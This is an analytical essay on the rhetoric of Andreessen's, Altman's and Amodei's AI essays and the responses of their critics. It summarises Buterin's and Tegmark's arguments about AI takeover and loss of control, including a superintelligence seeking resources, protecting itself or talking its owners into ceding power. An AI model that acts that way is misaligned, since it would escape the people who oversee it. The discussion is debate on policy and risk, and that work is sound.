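The essays also don't mention the people whose writing, pictures and code were used to train the models. Altman celebrates an algorithm that can learn "any distribution of data" without mentioning that much of the data had owners, few of whom had agreed to its use.

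## How the essays persuade

Andreessen presents the shared argument as a creed, Altman as a short announcement, and Amodei as a long series of guesses. These forms affect which claims a reader questions.

### Andreessen's creed

Most paragraphs in Andreessen's manifesto are one sentence long. Fortune's *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* (2023) likened the line breaks to a poem. A day later, Fortune (2023) found the style more notable than the substance and unkindly compared it to John Milton's blank verse.

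The most common sentence opening in Andreessen's text is "We believe". The political scientist Henry Farrell, writing on Crooked Timber, counted 113 uses of the phrase. A recount that includes the few uses in mid-sentence gives the same number, about one for every 46 words. Farrell concluded that the text is closer to an "apostolic credo" than to a political manifesto. The newsletter Disconnect similarly argued that Andreessen starts from faith instead of certainty and expects his readers to share it.

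The phrase "We believe" also makes very different statements look alike. "We believe markets lift people out of poverty" is a claim an economist could test. "We believe in bravery, in courage" expresses a value that almost nobody would dispute, and "We believe we should push to drop prices" is a proposal. A reader who has just agreed about courage may not notice that the next line needs evidence. After writing "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives", Andreessen drops the phrase for his harshest charge, that such deaths are a form of murder.

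Andreessen accuses technology's critics of lying before he sets out his own beliefs. In the first part, "Lies", he begins five sentences with "We are told" and lists ten charges against technology, from taking jobs to corrupting children. He doesn't say who makes them. Meyer thought he was attacking straw men and asked who was supposed to be saying all this. In the next part, "Truth", Andreessen announces that he brings "good news", the meaning of the word "gospel", in the only sentence where he calls himself "I". The order matters because a reader who accepts that critics of technology are lying has a reason to ignore them for the rest of the essay.

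Andreessen tries to convert his opponents more than he debates them. Near the end of his essay, he begins 13 sentences with "Our enemy is", then invites everyone to join him, including people still in a "self-imposed labyrinth of pain".

Andreessen lists 56 "patron saints" instead of citing sources, and promises that anyone who reads them will become a techno-optimist too. He rarely connects a saint to a particular statement, which makes his claims hard to check. The promise is also doubtful, because the list includes Bertrand Russell, who was a socialist for most of his life, and Andreessen counts socialism among his enemies. John Galt is also on the list, but he is a fictional character whose ideas appear mainly in a long speech in Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*.

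In *Manifestoes* (1999), the literary scholar Janet Lyon identified three features that make a text a manifesto: a short, heated history that leads to a present crisis, a list of grievances or demands, and blunt declarations by a "we" against an oppressor. Andreessen's text has all three. Altman's has no oppressor and no grievances, so Axios used the word loosely when it called his essay a manifesto. Martin Puchner added in *Poetry of the Revolution* (2006) that manifesto writers typically claim an authority they do not yet have. Andreessen was already very rich and influential, but the form let him write as though he were an outsider.

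### A sentence from 1909

In the part on "Technological Supermen", Andreessen says he will "paraphrase a manifesto of a different time and place" but does not name it. It is the founding manifesto of Futurism, an art movement that celebrated speed, machines and violence. The Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti published it in the French newspaper *Le Figaro* in February 1909. The left column gives a literal translation of Marinetti's French.

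| Marinetti, 1909 | Andreessen, 2023 |
|---|---|
| "There is no more beauty except in struggle." | "Beauty exists only in struggle." |
| "No masterpiece without an aggressive character." | "There is no masterpiece that has not an aggressive character." |
| "Poetry must be a violent assault on the unknown forces," | "Technology must be a violent assault on the forces of the unknown," |
| "to order them to lie down before man." | "to force them to bow before man." |

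Andreessen's only real change to Marinetti's sentence is to replace poetry with technology, which makes it less metaphorical because machines can subdue things. Two points further down his list, Marinetti glorified war as the world's only hygiene, and ten years later he co-wrote the manifesto of Mussolini's Fascist movement. Andreessen borrows neither the glorification of war nor the fascism, and quoting a Futurist does not make him a fascist. But he evidently knew the sentence was Marinetti's, since he names Marinetti as one of his patron saints, and he left readers to identify the source themselves.

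The sentence also fits badly with Andreessen's praise of markets for diverting people who would otherwise "raise armies" into peaceful work. His answer seems to be that people can satisfy the urge to conquer by building technology, but he still describes that building in the language of conquest.

### Altman's brevity

Altman's essay takes about five minutes to read. He explains the rise of AI in three words, "deep learning worked", and then in 15, adding that it improved predictably with scale and that "we dedicated increasing resources to it". By stating the word counts, he implies that the matter is simple and settled. The summary leaves out the disputed questions, including how long scaling will keep working and what it will cost.

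Altman also gives his forecast for superintelligence in days. "A few thousand days (!)" sounds like a countdown but is no more precise than "in a decade or so". The Algorithmic Bridge found the forecast no crazier than OpenAI's earlier ones, from which it differed mainly in its unit.

The title "The Intelligence Age" has a similar effect. Altman places this age after the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age. People named those periods in hindsight, but Altman is naming this one at what he calls its dawn. Siegler saw an attempt to "own the narrative" and thought Andreessen had been the most effective at this in recent years.

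Altman admits there are risks, but almost immediately argues that the benefits outweigh them. He says the story will not be "entirely positive", then in the same sentence calls the upside "so tremendous". Similarly, he warns of significant change in jobs, then reassures readers about its pace. Readers can see that he has considered the dangers, but he says little about what they are.

### Amodei's guesses

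Amodei begins with four reasons why he had avoided writing this kind of essay. He wanted to concentrate on risks, where effort makes more difference, and he did not want to sound like a propagandist, a prophet or a science-fiction writer. He then divides the future into five numbered fields and hedges throughout, using "guess" or "guesses" 11 times. Most of his 29 footnotes are caveats, definitions and asides. He also thanks seven named reviewers, which shows that he asked for criticism. In the footnotes he credits some of them with ideas and reports a counterargument from one, Brynjolfsson, but he does not say whether they accept his forecasts.

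Amodei hedges less as he goes on. He first guesses at 50 to 100 years' progress in biology, then drops the lower figure and forecasts a whole century's. By the time he turns to neuroscience, he is using "100 years of progress in 5-10 years" as a framework for further guesses.

His warnings about the genre make it possible to test the essay by his own standards.

- **Prophets.** Amodei objects to leaders who act as if they must bring about the future alone and who see technology in "essentially religious terms". He passes the first half of this test. He rarely mentions Anthropic, and he says the work will take many brave people and that "we" can play "some small role". He fails the second half. He predicts that many people will be "literally moved to tears", appeals to the "arc of the moral universe" and calls his vision "a thing of transcendent beauty". Even his title, from a 1967 poem by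 Richard Brautigan, attributes grace to machines.
- **Propaganda.** He does better here. Amodei sells no product in the essay, names objections and explains what could slow progress down. But he has chosen to describe a world in which "everything goes right", and his opening confession makes readers more willing to trust him. Sincere or not, an author who admits a temptation looks less likely to give in to it.
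- **Science fiction.** He mostly keeps to his rule by leaving out space travel and setting mind uploading aside. He then closes with a novel by Iain M. Banks, and concedes in a footnote that he is breaking the rule.

Amodei's sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is grander. It opens with a scene about meeting aliens and describes a "rite of passage" that will "test who we are as a species". Amodei writes that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power". The passive voice obscures who would hand over that power, and his own company is one of the main candidates.

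### What the three styles have in common

All three authors present history as progress that will continue. Andreessen writes six sentences on the pattern "We had a problem of darkness, so we invented electric lighting". In the seventh he switches to the present tense, saying that people have a problem of poverty, so they "invent technology to create abundance", which presents a hope as one more achievement in the list. Altman begins with today's grandparents and ends a hundred years from now, with no setback in between. Amodei mentions setbacks, such as the world wars, but concludes that AI would more quickly take humanity where it "was already headed".

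The essays also combine claims of inevitability with calls to act. Andreessen believes the techno-capital machine "never ends", yet wants people to ensure that it continues. Altman is "confident we'll get there", yet warns against building too little infrastructure. Only Amodei resolves the tension, by treating AI's basic development as close to inevitable and its risks as open to influence. The combination is useful even when unresolved, because the claim of inevitability discourages opponents while the urgency recruits supporters.

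Much of that urgency depends on an undefined "we". Altman uses the word about 35 times. When he writes that "we" have figured out how to turn sand into chips, he must mean humanity, but the "we" who dedicated increasing resources to deep learning were a few companies and their investors. The Algorithmic Bridge takes the "we" in "we will solve the remaining problems" to mean AI companies. Andreessen's "we" is usually the techno-optimists, but in "the energy consumption level we have" it means Americans or people in rich countries. These shifts can lead readers who feel part of humanity's achievements to feel responsible for a company's plans too.

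People who do not sell AI use this device too. The March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?", although few of its readers had any say in that decision.

A more serious suspicion is that the authors describe benefits concretely and harms abstractly. The table lists the most specific examples in each essay.

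| | Benefits | Harms from AI or other technology | Harms from having too little of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | New cures, fewer deaths from car crashes and friendly fire, goods as cheap as pencils | Machines make some decisions for people | Starvation, preventable deaths, the ruin of the Aral Sea |
| Altman | Tutors in any subject, a team of virtual experts, any software on request, help with medical care, a fixed climate, a space colony, all of physics | Changes in the labor market, "good and bad" | Wars over scarce AI, AI mostly for the rich |
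| Amodei | 95% less cancer, lifespans of 150 years, 20% annual growth in poor countries | Better propaganda and surveillance, an underclass of people who refuse AI, workers with no economic role | Autocracies overpower democracies that fall behind |

Altman names seven specific benefits and three specific harms. Only one of the harms would come from AI itself; the other two would come from building too little of it. Andreessen lists ten charges against technology only to dismiss them. The one harm he clearly grants is a loss of choice, which he calls "more than offset". Both men describe suffering vividly when they attribute it to a shortage of technology. But Andreessen's best example, the Aral Sea, shows technology causing harm, because the sea dried up after Soviet engineers diverted its rivers to irrigate cotton.

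Amodei is more specific about harms than Andreessen or Altman, but in his first essay he puts numbers only on the benefits. He says that the upside is his subject there, and in the sequel he gives figures for harms, such as the share of entry-level office jobs that AI could displace. The imbalance in the first essay therefore comes from his choice of subject and does not show that he ignores the dangers.

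### Promises that attract money

Since the 1990s, scholars in the sociology of expectations have studied how forecasts about technology affect its development. When someone with standing announces what a technology will do, investors commit money, engineers commit their careers and governments make plans. These commitments make the promised result more likely, but they also make it harder to back out, so the promise becomes an obligation. In the classic example, Moore's law, chip makers planned their products around the forecast, which helped it come true.

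*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) draws on Bareis and Katzenbach's study of national AI policies in China, the United States, France and Germany. They call the last stage "lock-in", when investments must produce returns and promises must be kept.

Altman's essay fits this theory best, because he asks for the chips and energy his forecast requires. The Algorithmic Bridge first read it as an investor pitch written as a philosophical essay, then doubted that reading because OpenAI already had more interested investors than it needed. But a promise can also attract other allies, and a company that wants new power plants needs support from governments, utilities and voters too.

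A related idea is the sociotechnical imaginary, Sheila Jasanoff's term for a collective vision of technology's role in society. One person's essay becomes an imaginary only if institutions take it up. There are signs of this. OpenAI has reused Altman's title for a policy paper and a blog, and in January 2026 a16z republished a 2023 podcast episode, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, in which the two answer listeners' questions about the essay. But other visions compete with theirs. *The Stories We Govern By* also cites Bakiner's study of 302 responses to the draft EU AI Act, which found that groups framed their concerns in conflicting ways.

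*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) compares Altman's essay with Amodei's and finds that they differ in style but share the same rhetorical structure. It acknowledges that imitation, coordination or shared market pressures may explain part of the similarity, which is a sensible caution because Amodei published only weeks after Altman. Andreessen does not run an AI laboratory but uses several of the same devices, which suggests that they are features of techno-optimist writing more generally. The paper is less reliable on detail. For example, it says Altman writes in the first person singular throughout, but he uses "I" only six times.

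*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) analyzes a wider sample, with two texts each by seven technology executives and investors, including all three essays. It uses critical discourse analysis, a method for studying how language supports or challenges power. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, are missing because they had published no eligible texts, so the sample favors people who write essays. Because the sample includes only industry leaders, it also cannot show which writing habits are unique to them. Researchers would need to analyze essays by the leaders' opponents in the same way to find out.

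*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) goes furthest, describing a loop in which uncertainty about AGI leaves room for dramatic stories, which then increase both the hype and the uncertainty. According to the paper, blog posts by technology leaders help sustain this loop because readers take them for objective knowledge. This is a plausible account of how hype lasts. But the paper also calls AGI "less the product of scientific progress than of financial and political agendas", which does not follow, because a promise can raise money and still be true. The models have also improved a great deal since. The theory explains why people make and repeat such forecasts, but judging whether the forecasts are right requires looking at the technology.

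### Grosser's redactions

The day after Andreessen's manifesto appeared, the artist Ben Grosser responded with *Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto as Redaction Poetry*, which hides most of the manifesto's words. Grosser called the original a "growth-obsessed screed". The text he left visible is mostly "growth", "more", "markets" and "infinite", followed by "we are conquerors". He also redacted the legal notice at the bottom of the page, repeatedly leaving the word "investments" visible.

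He also turned Altman's essay into redaction poetry in September 2024. In *“The Intelligence Age” as Redaction Poetry*, he wrote that he wanted to reduce the essay to its "most more-obsessed essence".

Grosser's redactions make repetition easy to see. Andreessen uses "growth" 15 times in his short section on technology, which a reader caught up in the argument may not notice. But the redactions can also reverse what an author wrote. Andreessen says markets are "generative, not exploitative", and the redacted line reads "We believe markets are exploitative". Altman warns that AI will become "mostly a tool for rich people" if there is too little infrastructure, and Grosser keeps the outcome but removes the condition. The last "more" he leaves visible in Altman's essay comes from the statement that jobs will change "more slowly". The redactions are fair enough as satire, but they show only the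 authors' favorite words and are not reliable evidence about their arguments.

### What financial interest does to an argument

All three authors stood to gain if readers believed them. They could still be right, and their stake in AI may have followed from their beliefs, since people who expect great things from AI are more likely to invest in it or start AI companies. That stake matters more when readers can't check a claim for themselves.

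Anyone can check Andreessen's figure for carbon emissions or Amodei's point that cells grow at their own pace, so it hardly matters who makes these claims. When Altman writes that he is confident superintelligence will arrive, he gives little evidence beyond the record of scaling and asks readers to rely on his judgment. Amodei similarly bases his tenfold figure partly on his "general experience as a biologist". Both know things outsiders do not, which makes their judgment valuable, but they also have an interest in AI's success, which makes that judgment harder to interpret.

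Suppose a chief executive who privately expects a breakthrough has a 90% chance of publishing an optimistic essay, and one who does not has an 80% chance. A reader who puts the probability that the executive expects a breakthrough at 50% should raise it only to 53% after seeing the essay. For an expert with nothing to gain, the chances might be 60% and 10%, and the same essay would raise the reader's estimate from 50% to 86%.

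Self-interest also affects what authors leave out, and readers can't find omissions just by checking what an essay says. They can partly correct for this by giving more weight to statements that go against the author's interests. Amodei's list of things that intelligence cannot speed up is a good example, because it lowers what investors and customers can expect from his own product. Altman's warning that AI could become mostly a tool for the rich is a weaker example, because his remedy is more of the computing power that OpenAI wants to buy.

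## What critics and supporters said

Some of the warmest praise for Andreessen's manifesto came from people with business ties to him. Tobias Lütke, co-founder of the e-commerce company Shopify, and Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, welcomed it. Andreessen and Lütke sat on Coinbase's board. The investor Steven Sinofsky, who was a board partner at Andreessen's firm, a16z, also welcomed it. Their praise is weak evidence that Andreessen was right, though it shows that he spoke for his circle.

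James Pethokoukis, an analyst at the free-market American Enterprise Institute, made a better case for Andreessen in *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics* (2023). He thought the hostile reviewers in TechCrunch, Gizmodo and the *Financial Times* did not understand why nearly everyone used to be poor and why that has changed. One of them, Gizmodo's Lucas Ropek, had called the manifesto "a big apology for unrestrained capitalism". History supports Pethokoukis on the value of markets, but it does not settle Ropek's complaint about the lack of restraint. Denmark and the United States both grew rich with markets, and they tax and regulate them very differently.

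Amodei's admirers had other reasons for supporting him. The e-Discovery Team, for example, trusted him because he was a scientist known for caution. Because he gave details, critics could also dispute specific parts of his plan, such as the entente strategy.

### Critics who see a defense of private power

The historian Adam Tooze discussed Andreessen's manifesto on the podcast he hosts with Cameron Abadi for Foreign Policy. The magazine's introduction to the episode called the essay "a jingoistic glorification of late-stage capitalism and American nationalism". Tooze saw a "faith-based view of history" and compared it to Whig history, which describes the past as steady progress toward the present. This criticism addresses Andreessen's argument, because he supports his prediction that technology will end poverty largely by listing the problems it has already solved. If unions, public health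 campaigns and welfare states helped solve those problems, the list does not show what technology and markets could do alone. Tooze also thought the manifesto served the narrow interests of venture capitalists, which may be true but concerns Andreessen's motives rather than his argument.

In a Crooked Timber post, Henry Farrell compares Andreessen to the French thinker Henri de Saint-Simon's followers, who believed in the early 19th century that engineers should reorganize society along rational lines. Hayek, one of Andreessen's patron saints, attacked this belief as the "religion of the engineers". Andreessen glorifies markets where the Saint-Simonians glorified the state, but Farrell argues that both use a grand future to dismiss present disagreements and treat anyone who opposes a small elite as an enemy of progress.

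Farrell takes his main objection from *Power and Progress* (2023), in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new technology benefits most people only when the people it affects can organize and push back. Employers can choose whether to use AI to help workers, replace them or watch them more closely. Andreessen would have to show that competition alone leads employers to use it to help workers, and he doesn't try. Farrell also calls the manifesto a "prosperity gospel for venture capitalists", but this criticism addresses only why people believe it.

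Elizabeth Spiers wrote in the *New York Times* that Andreessen's manifesto had "the pathos of the Unabomber manifesto" without its coherence. She also linked him to neoreaction, a movement that would replace democracy with rule by a capable few. Andreessen names Nick Land, one of the movement's leading thinkers, as a patron saint. He attacks experts for being "unelected, and unaccountable", a description that fits venture capitalists equally well. But he wants democracies to be strong and never proposes to abolish elections, so Spiers's case depends more on the thinkers he names than on what he recommends.

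TechCrunch titled its review of the manifesto with a question about when Andreessen had last talked to a poor person. He and Horowitz responded in a podcast episode they posted nine days after the manifesto. Horowitz said that Andreessen grew up in a small Wisconsin town, went to bad public schools and got no money from home, whereas the reviewers had attended expensive schools. This answers the title, but the reviewers' schooling is no better a guide to who is right than Andreessen's wealth.

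Andreessen then replied more fully, calling the review an example of a "luxury belief", according to the transcript of Horowitz and Andreessen. The writer Rob Henderson uses that term for a mistaken idea whose holders are rich enough to escape its consequences. Andreessen argued that the poor gain most from markets. As workers, they can choose among many employers, while someone who falls out of favor with a communist state has nowhere else to go. As consumers, they benefit from falling prices. He cited China, where he said living standards rise whenever the Communist Party loosens its control of trade.

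Andreessen makes a good argument against central planning, but his reviewers had not proposed it. They disagree with him about how much regulation and redistribution a market economy should have, and the failure of communism is little evidence on that question. Andreessen's own view could also be called a luxury belief, since he would be comfortable even if he were wrong about AI and jobs.

He also got an important fact wrong. He said the 1990s fear of a "digital divide" between those who could afford computers and those who couldn't had proved so mistaken that more people now had smartphones and internet access than had electricity or running water at home. In 2023 about 5.4 billion people used the internet, and more than 7 billion had electricity. A weaker version of his broader point is still true, because phones did become cheap and spread very quickly.

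A reader commenting on Crooked Timber pointed out that Andreessen and his wife had objected when Atherton, the wealthy California town where he lived, considered allowing just over 100 apartments. They warned in a letter that the plan would "MASSIVELY decrease our home values". This is a charge of hypocrisy, but it also supports Andreessen's claim that people keep housing expensive by blocking supply. It suggests, however, that he misplaces the blame, since his list of enemies includes bureaucracy and central planning but not homeowners protecting the value of their property.

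### TESCREAL and the wider ideology

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres criticize the beliefs behind the pursuit of AGI in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Many of their followers hope technology will let people, or whatever succeeds them, escape human limits and spread through space. Gebru and Torres trace these hopes to early 20th-century eugenics, whose supporters wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Andreessen responded to the term by putting "TESCREAList" in his social media profile.

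The history is worth knowing, but an idea's origins can't show that it is false. The label also covers people who want opposite things, such as Andreessen, who dismisses existential risk, and effective altruists who worry about it. Gebru and Torres reply that the two camps want the same future and differ mainly about the dangers of getting there. That fairly describes Andreessen and Amodei, but not everyone who worries about AI.

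Their engineering objection is much stronger. A normal product has a stated purpose, so engineers can test whether it is safe for that purpose. AGI is supposed to do almost anything, which is too broad for any set of tests to cover. They would rather developers build specialized systems with defined uses. Andreessen, Altman and Amodei all promise benefits from general systems, but none of their essays explains how to test one.

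The science writer Adam Becker is harsher about the people involved. His book *More Everything Forever* (2025) argues that technology billionaires reduce every problem to a technical one, which conveniently makes the growth of their companies look like a moral duty. He is more persuasive on particular claims. Altman has suggested that a superintelligence could tell people how to make cheap clean energy and capture carbon on a planetary scale. Becker objects that people already know how to cut emissions and that politics is the main obstacle. Altman could answer that cheaper technology makes the politics easier, as it has with solar panels, but making solar panels cheap took legislation and public money.

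### Optimists who disagree

The statistician Nate Silver counted about 108 statements in Andreessen's manifesto and agreed with 84% of them. He thought others were exaggerated, and he rejected Andreessen's accelerationism for AI that might threaten human survival. The percentage overstates how much the two men agree, because it gives every statement equal weight. A reader can agree that markets reduce poverty and that courage is a virtue but still reject accelerating such AI, the recommendation that would be hardest to reverse.

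Mark Buchanan, a physicist who also considers himself a techno-optimist, found Andreessen's manifesto "wildly oversimplified" and closer to utopianism. He pointed to researchers developing safer plastics and better ways to recycle them. They advance technology by taking its side effects seriously, yet Andreessen lists sustainability as an enemy.

Meyer, who wants the abundance Andreessen describes, similarly regards risk management and tech ethics as "modifiers" that help a society choose its route there. He accepts that Andreessen has some real opponents, such as Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, who sees no positive use for generative AI given the incentives of large technology companies. But he objects that Andreessen attacks everyone whose views fall between Whittaker's and Andreessen's.

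According to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), Andreessen "jumps the shark" near the end of the manifesto, where he lists his enemies. All these critics were potential allies, and he lost them by treating their caution as hostility.

### Buterin's defensive accelerationism

The most developed alternative came from Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the blockchain Ethereum. Fortune (2023) described his essay, *My techno-optimism* (2023), as a 10,000-word response to the manifesto, which makes it about twice as long. Buterin begins by agreeing with Andreessen. He points to a chart of life expectancy over the past century, on which both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward appear only as dips in a huge rise. He argues that delaying technology by even a decade would therefore lead to a great many deaths. He thinks American drug regulators are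 much too slow, and says that he criticizes progress "with a heavy heart".

Buterin disagrees with Andreessen about how societies deal with the harm technology does. One generation of technology often causes a problem that the next one fixes, but Buterin argues that people have to decide to fix it. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels became cheap after decades of public concern and funding. He credits this deliberate effort rather than an "inexorable 'techno-capital machine'." He therefore argues that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit won't automatically find the right direction.

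Buterin thinks AI calls for special care because it is a new kind of mind that could overtake people. He gives three reasons for concern:

- **Extinction.** An AI with almost any goal would benefit from more resources and from protecting itself, and people both use resources and pose a threat to it. He cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers put the chance of extinction at 5% to 10% on average, about a person's chance of dying from an injury.
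- **Irrelevance.** A friendly superintelligence might keep people comfortable and make every important decision itself. People could try to stay in charge, but Buterin compares this to an eight-year-old owning an adult slave, who could probably talk the child into signing a release.
- **Permanent dictatorship.** Rulers have always had limited attention and needed the cooperation of soldiers. OpenAI served more than 100 million customers with about 500 employees, and similar tools could let 500 people control a country. Robot soldiers would never refuse an order.

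The last of these is close to the worry Dean Ball later raised on OpenAI's own blog.

Buterin calls his answer d/acc. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential, and the rest is a play on e/acc. He wants people to speed up work on technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack. Defense saves lives directly, and he thinks it also protects freedom. Switzerland can leave most power to its regions partly because mountains make it hard to invade. In the same way, a city with clean indoor air has less reason to lock people down during an epidemic, and a secure computer network gives the police less reason to spy on everyone in search of hackers.

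*My techno-optimism* applies the idea to four areas:

| Area | Threats | Defenses Buterin favors |
|---|---|---|
| Physical infrastructure | War and the collapse of supply chains | Satellite internet, tools for living without long supply chains, eventually settlements on other planets |
| Biology | Natural and engineered pandemics | Air filters, ultraviolet light that kills germs, early detection, open-source vaccines that people can make locally |
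| Computer security | Hacking, surveillance and dependence on a few companies | Safer chips and operating systems, blockchains, ways to prove a fact such as citizenship without revealing one's identity |
| Information | Scams and falsehoods, where people disagree about who the attacker is | Community Notes, which shows corrections to posts on X that users across the political spectrum approve, and prediction markets |

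Buterin admits that these defenses do not solve the problem of superintelligence. One of the three approaches he considers is to let a single international body build it, but people do not seem to trust anyone with that much power. In nine small Twitter polls, he asked whether people would prefer that one group get a ten-year monopoly on advanced AI or that everyone wait ten years. Waiting won all nine polls, whichever group he proposed, and won seven of them by at least two to one. His followers are not a representative sample of the public.

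Another possibility is to have many companies build competing AIs so that none can dominate. Buterin has tried something similar at Ethereum, where one piece of software once ran more than 70% of a crucial part of the network. Its share fell below 45% only because people worked to reduce it. He expects a balance among superintelligent AIs to be even less stable, because the leading AI could improve itself and pull further ahead.

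He prefers the third path, in which people merge with AI and so remain part of the superintelligence. It would start with tools that let a person guide each stage of a task, then move to devices that connect brains to computers, and perhaps end with people copying their minds into software. He also thinks d/acc has a better message for engineers because it gives them something useful and profitable to build, while AI safety advocates mostly tell them to stop and e/acc supporters tell them they are already heroes.

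Buterin's essay seems to have worked as a message. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, said he particularly liked it. By the time of the interview, the startup investor Entrepreneur First had created a program for founders called "def/acc". The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), praised Buterin for using market forces "without lionizing them" and for accepting tensions that e/acc and its opponents both smooth over.

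Nielsen also identified the largest gap, which is that Buterin doesn't specify what would change the incentives if profit does not steer technology toward defense. Safety is often a public good, meaning that people benefit whether or not they pay, so companies supply too little of it. Much of the pandemic work Buterin describes, for example, is funded by two organizations that he says began with "a large accidental windfall" of Shiba Inu coins, a joke cryptocurrency, and such windfalls are not a reliable source of funding.

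Some technologies also help both attackers and defenders. Software that finds security flaws, for example, can help a system's owner or a thief, depending on who runs it first. Buterin concedes that the categories of offense and defense have blurred edges, as freedom and equality do, but he reasonably denies that this makes them useless. But AI itself falls in between, so a developer can't decide whether to train the next model just by knowing that defense is good.

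Timing is a harder problem. London's smog and the ozone hole did damage for years before people dealt with them, and people survived to learn from both. Buterin himself says a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors. Merging with AI would help only if it happened before superintelligence arrived, and copying a mind looks much harder than building a powerful AI. Even Amodei doubted that minds could be copied within ten years. In *d/acc: one year later*, from January 2025, Buterin added a backup plan to develop the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

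Buterin also has an interest here, because blockchains are one of his main defenses and wider use of them would benefit Ethereum. He is more open about this than Andreessen is about his investments, and says at the start that the essay explains his work on blockchains. His case for air filters and vaccines doesn't depend on blockchains.

### Critics who fear losing control

Andreessen wrote in "Why AI Will Save the World" that AI is code that people own and control. In June 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel responded in *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI*, calling the idea that people completely control whatever they build "obviously false" (Patel, 2023). He thought a programmer like Andreessen should know that, and gave the example of the Chernobyl nuclear plant, whose engineers did not want it to melt down.

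Andreessen has not always claimed that people control AI. In *The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark quotes him as writing that AI has turned out to be "gloriously, inherently uncontrollable". Andreessen may have meant only that users can get chatbots to say things their makers tried to prevent. Even so, if a company can't control what its chatbot says, people have some reason to doubt that it could control a much more capable system.

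Andreessen appeared on Patel's podcast earlier in 2023 but later blocked him on Twitter. He discussed the risk of runaway AI at more length with friendlier hosts, in Aarthi and Sriram's *Marc Andreessen on AI saving us all*. Sriram Krishnan, one of the hosts, was then a partner at a16z.

On the podcast about the manifesto, a listener asked what "effective pessimism" would look like. Andreessen conceded more than he had in the text, saying that people have used virtually every technology for both good and bad, starting with fire, which cooked food and burned down cities. But he thought people should embrace technology and deal with problems as they arise, because pessimists tend to slide into bitterness and then demand draconian policies. Horowitz cited a remark by Andy Grove, the former head of Intel, that asking whether the microprocessor is good or bad is like asking the same about steel.

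Andreessen's example of dangerous pessimism was the effective ban on nuclear power that he said governments imposed in the 1970s and 1980s. He argued that the lost plants would have deprived Russia of the oil money that pays for its war in Ukraine. That claim is doubtful, because nuclear plants replace coal and gas much more than oil, which people burn mainly in vehicles. The example does show that excessive caution can harm people, but it does not address Patel's worry about problems that people might be unable to deal with once they arise.

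The two men also argued that inventors are often bad at predicting how people will use their inventions, so society should not give them special authority over policy. This was a reasonable answer to anyone who defers to AI pioneers just for being pioneers. It also weakens the authority of Altman and Amodei when they promise abundance, and that of Andreessen, who helped invent the web browser.

By April 2026 Andreessen was also arguing that utopians and doomers both expect change too quickly, because the world is messy and has eight billion people in it, according to a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026). This is more moderate than the manifesto's "intelligence takeoff" and closer to Amodei's list of things that intelligence cannot speed up. If he is right, AI will also take longer to save the lives he expects it to save, and fewer of them would be lost to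 a short delay for safety.

### Tegmark's case against the entente

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. He answered *Machines of Loving Grace* within weeks in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), where he objects to Amodei's plan for democracies to gain a lead in powerful AI by "scaling quickly". He expects China to respond by racing too, and both sides to neglect safety to win.

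Tegmark calls the race between countries to build AGI a "suicide race" because he thinks people are closer to building it than to learning how to control it. In his view, whichever country finished first would lose control of its own system, and everyone would lose. In a normal arms race, the winner ends up better off than the loser. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", but Tegmark predicts something closer to permanent totalitarian rule by a machine.

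Tegmark's argument depends on how likely a loss of control is and how much racing adds to that risk. Suppose a country values its own safe victory at 10, a rival's at –10 and a loss of control at –100. If two equal rivals race and the chance of losing control is 20%, each expects –20, because the possible victories and defeats cancel out. If one quits and the other then slows down enough to cut that chance to 5%, the country that quit expects –14.5, which is better than racing even though its rival will probably win. But if racing creates only a 10% risk, a country expects –10 from racing and still –14.5 from quitting. Someone who fears a rival's victory more than a loss of control could therefore accept all of Tegmark's logic and keep racing.

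Tegmark proposes that each country adopt AI safety standards out of self-interest, as countries do for drugs and aircraft. Companies could go "full steam ahead" with what he calls tool AI, which people can control and use for specific goals. He thinks this would deliver nearly everything people now hope for, including medical advances and safer roads. Before developing or releasing AGI, a company would have to quantify the risk and show that it was low enough. He notes that regulators already require this of nuclear reactors, whose chance of a meltdown must be below 0.0001% a year. Once both countries had such rules, they could press the rest of the world to follow.

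Tegmark's tool AI is safe partly by definition, because the term excludes any system that people cannot control. Regulators would still have the difficult work of deciding which systems qualify. Nobody knows how to calculate the chance that an AGI will escape control, so his standard would amount to a ban on AGI for now. Tegmark accepts that, and says beneficial AGI would be worth waiting another couple of decades for. If Amodei is right that tools alone would not produce the same cures, such a wait could delay the cures he forecasts.

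Amodei agrees with Tegmark that people could lose control of AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he defends the entente partly as a way to reduce that risk. He argues that keeping advanced chips from China gives democracies a lead of a few years, and that they can use some of that time to build AI more carefully. This answers Tegmark's objection only if the chip controls work and the leading companies slow down. The controls also do nothing to slow the race among American companies.

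Tegmark has since described a split among people who work on AI safety. One camp believes that superintelligence is inevitable and that its own side should therefore build it first. This description fits Amodei's position in 2024 well, but less so by September 2026, when he called for a slower pace.

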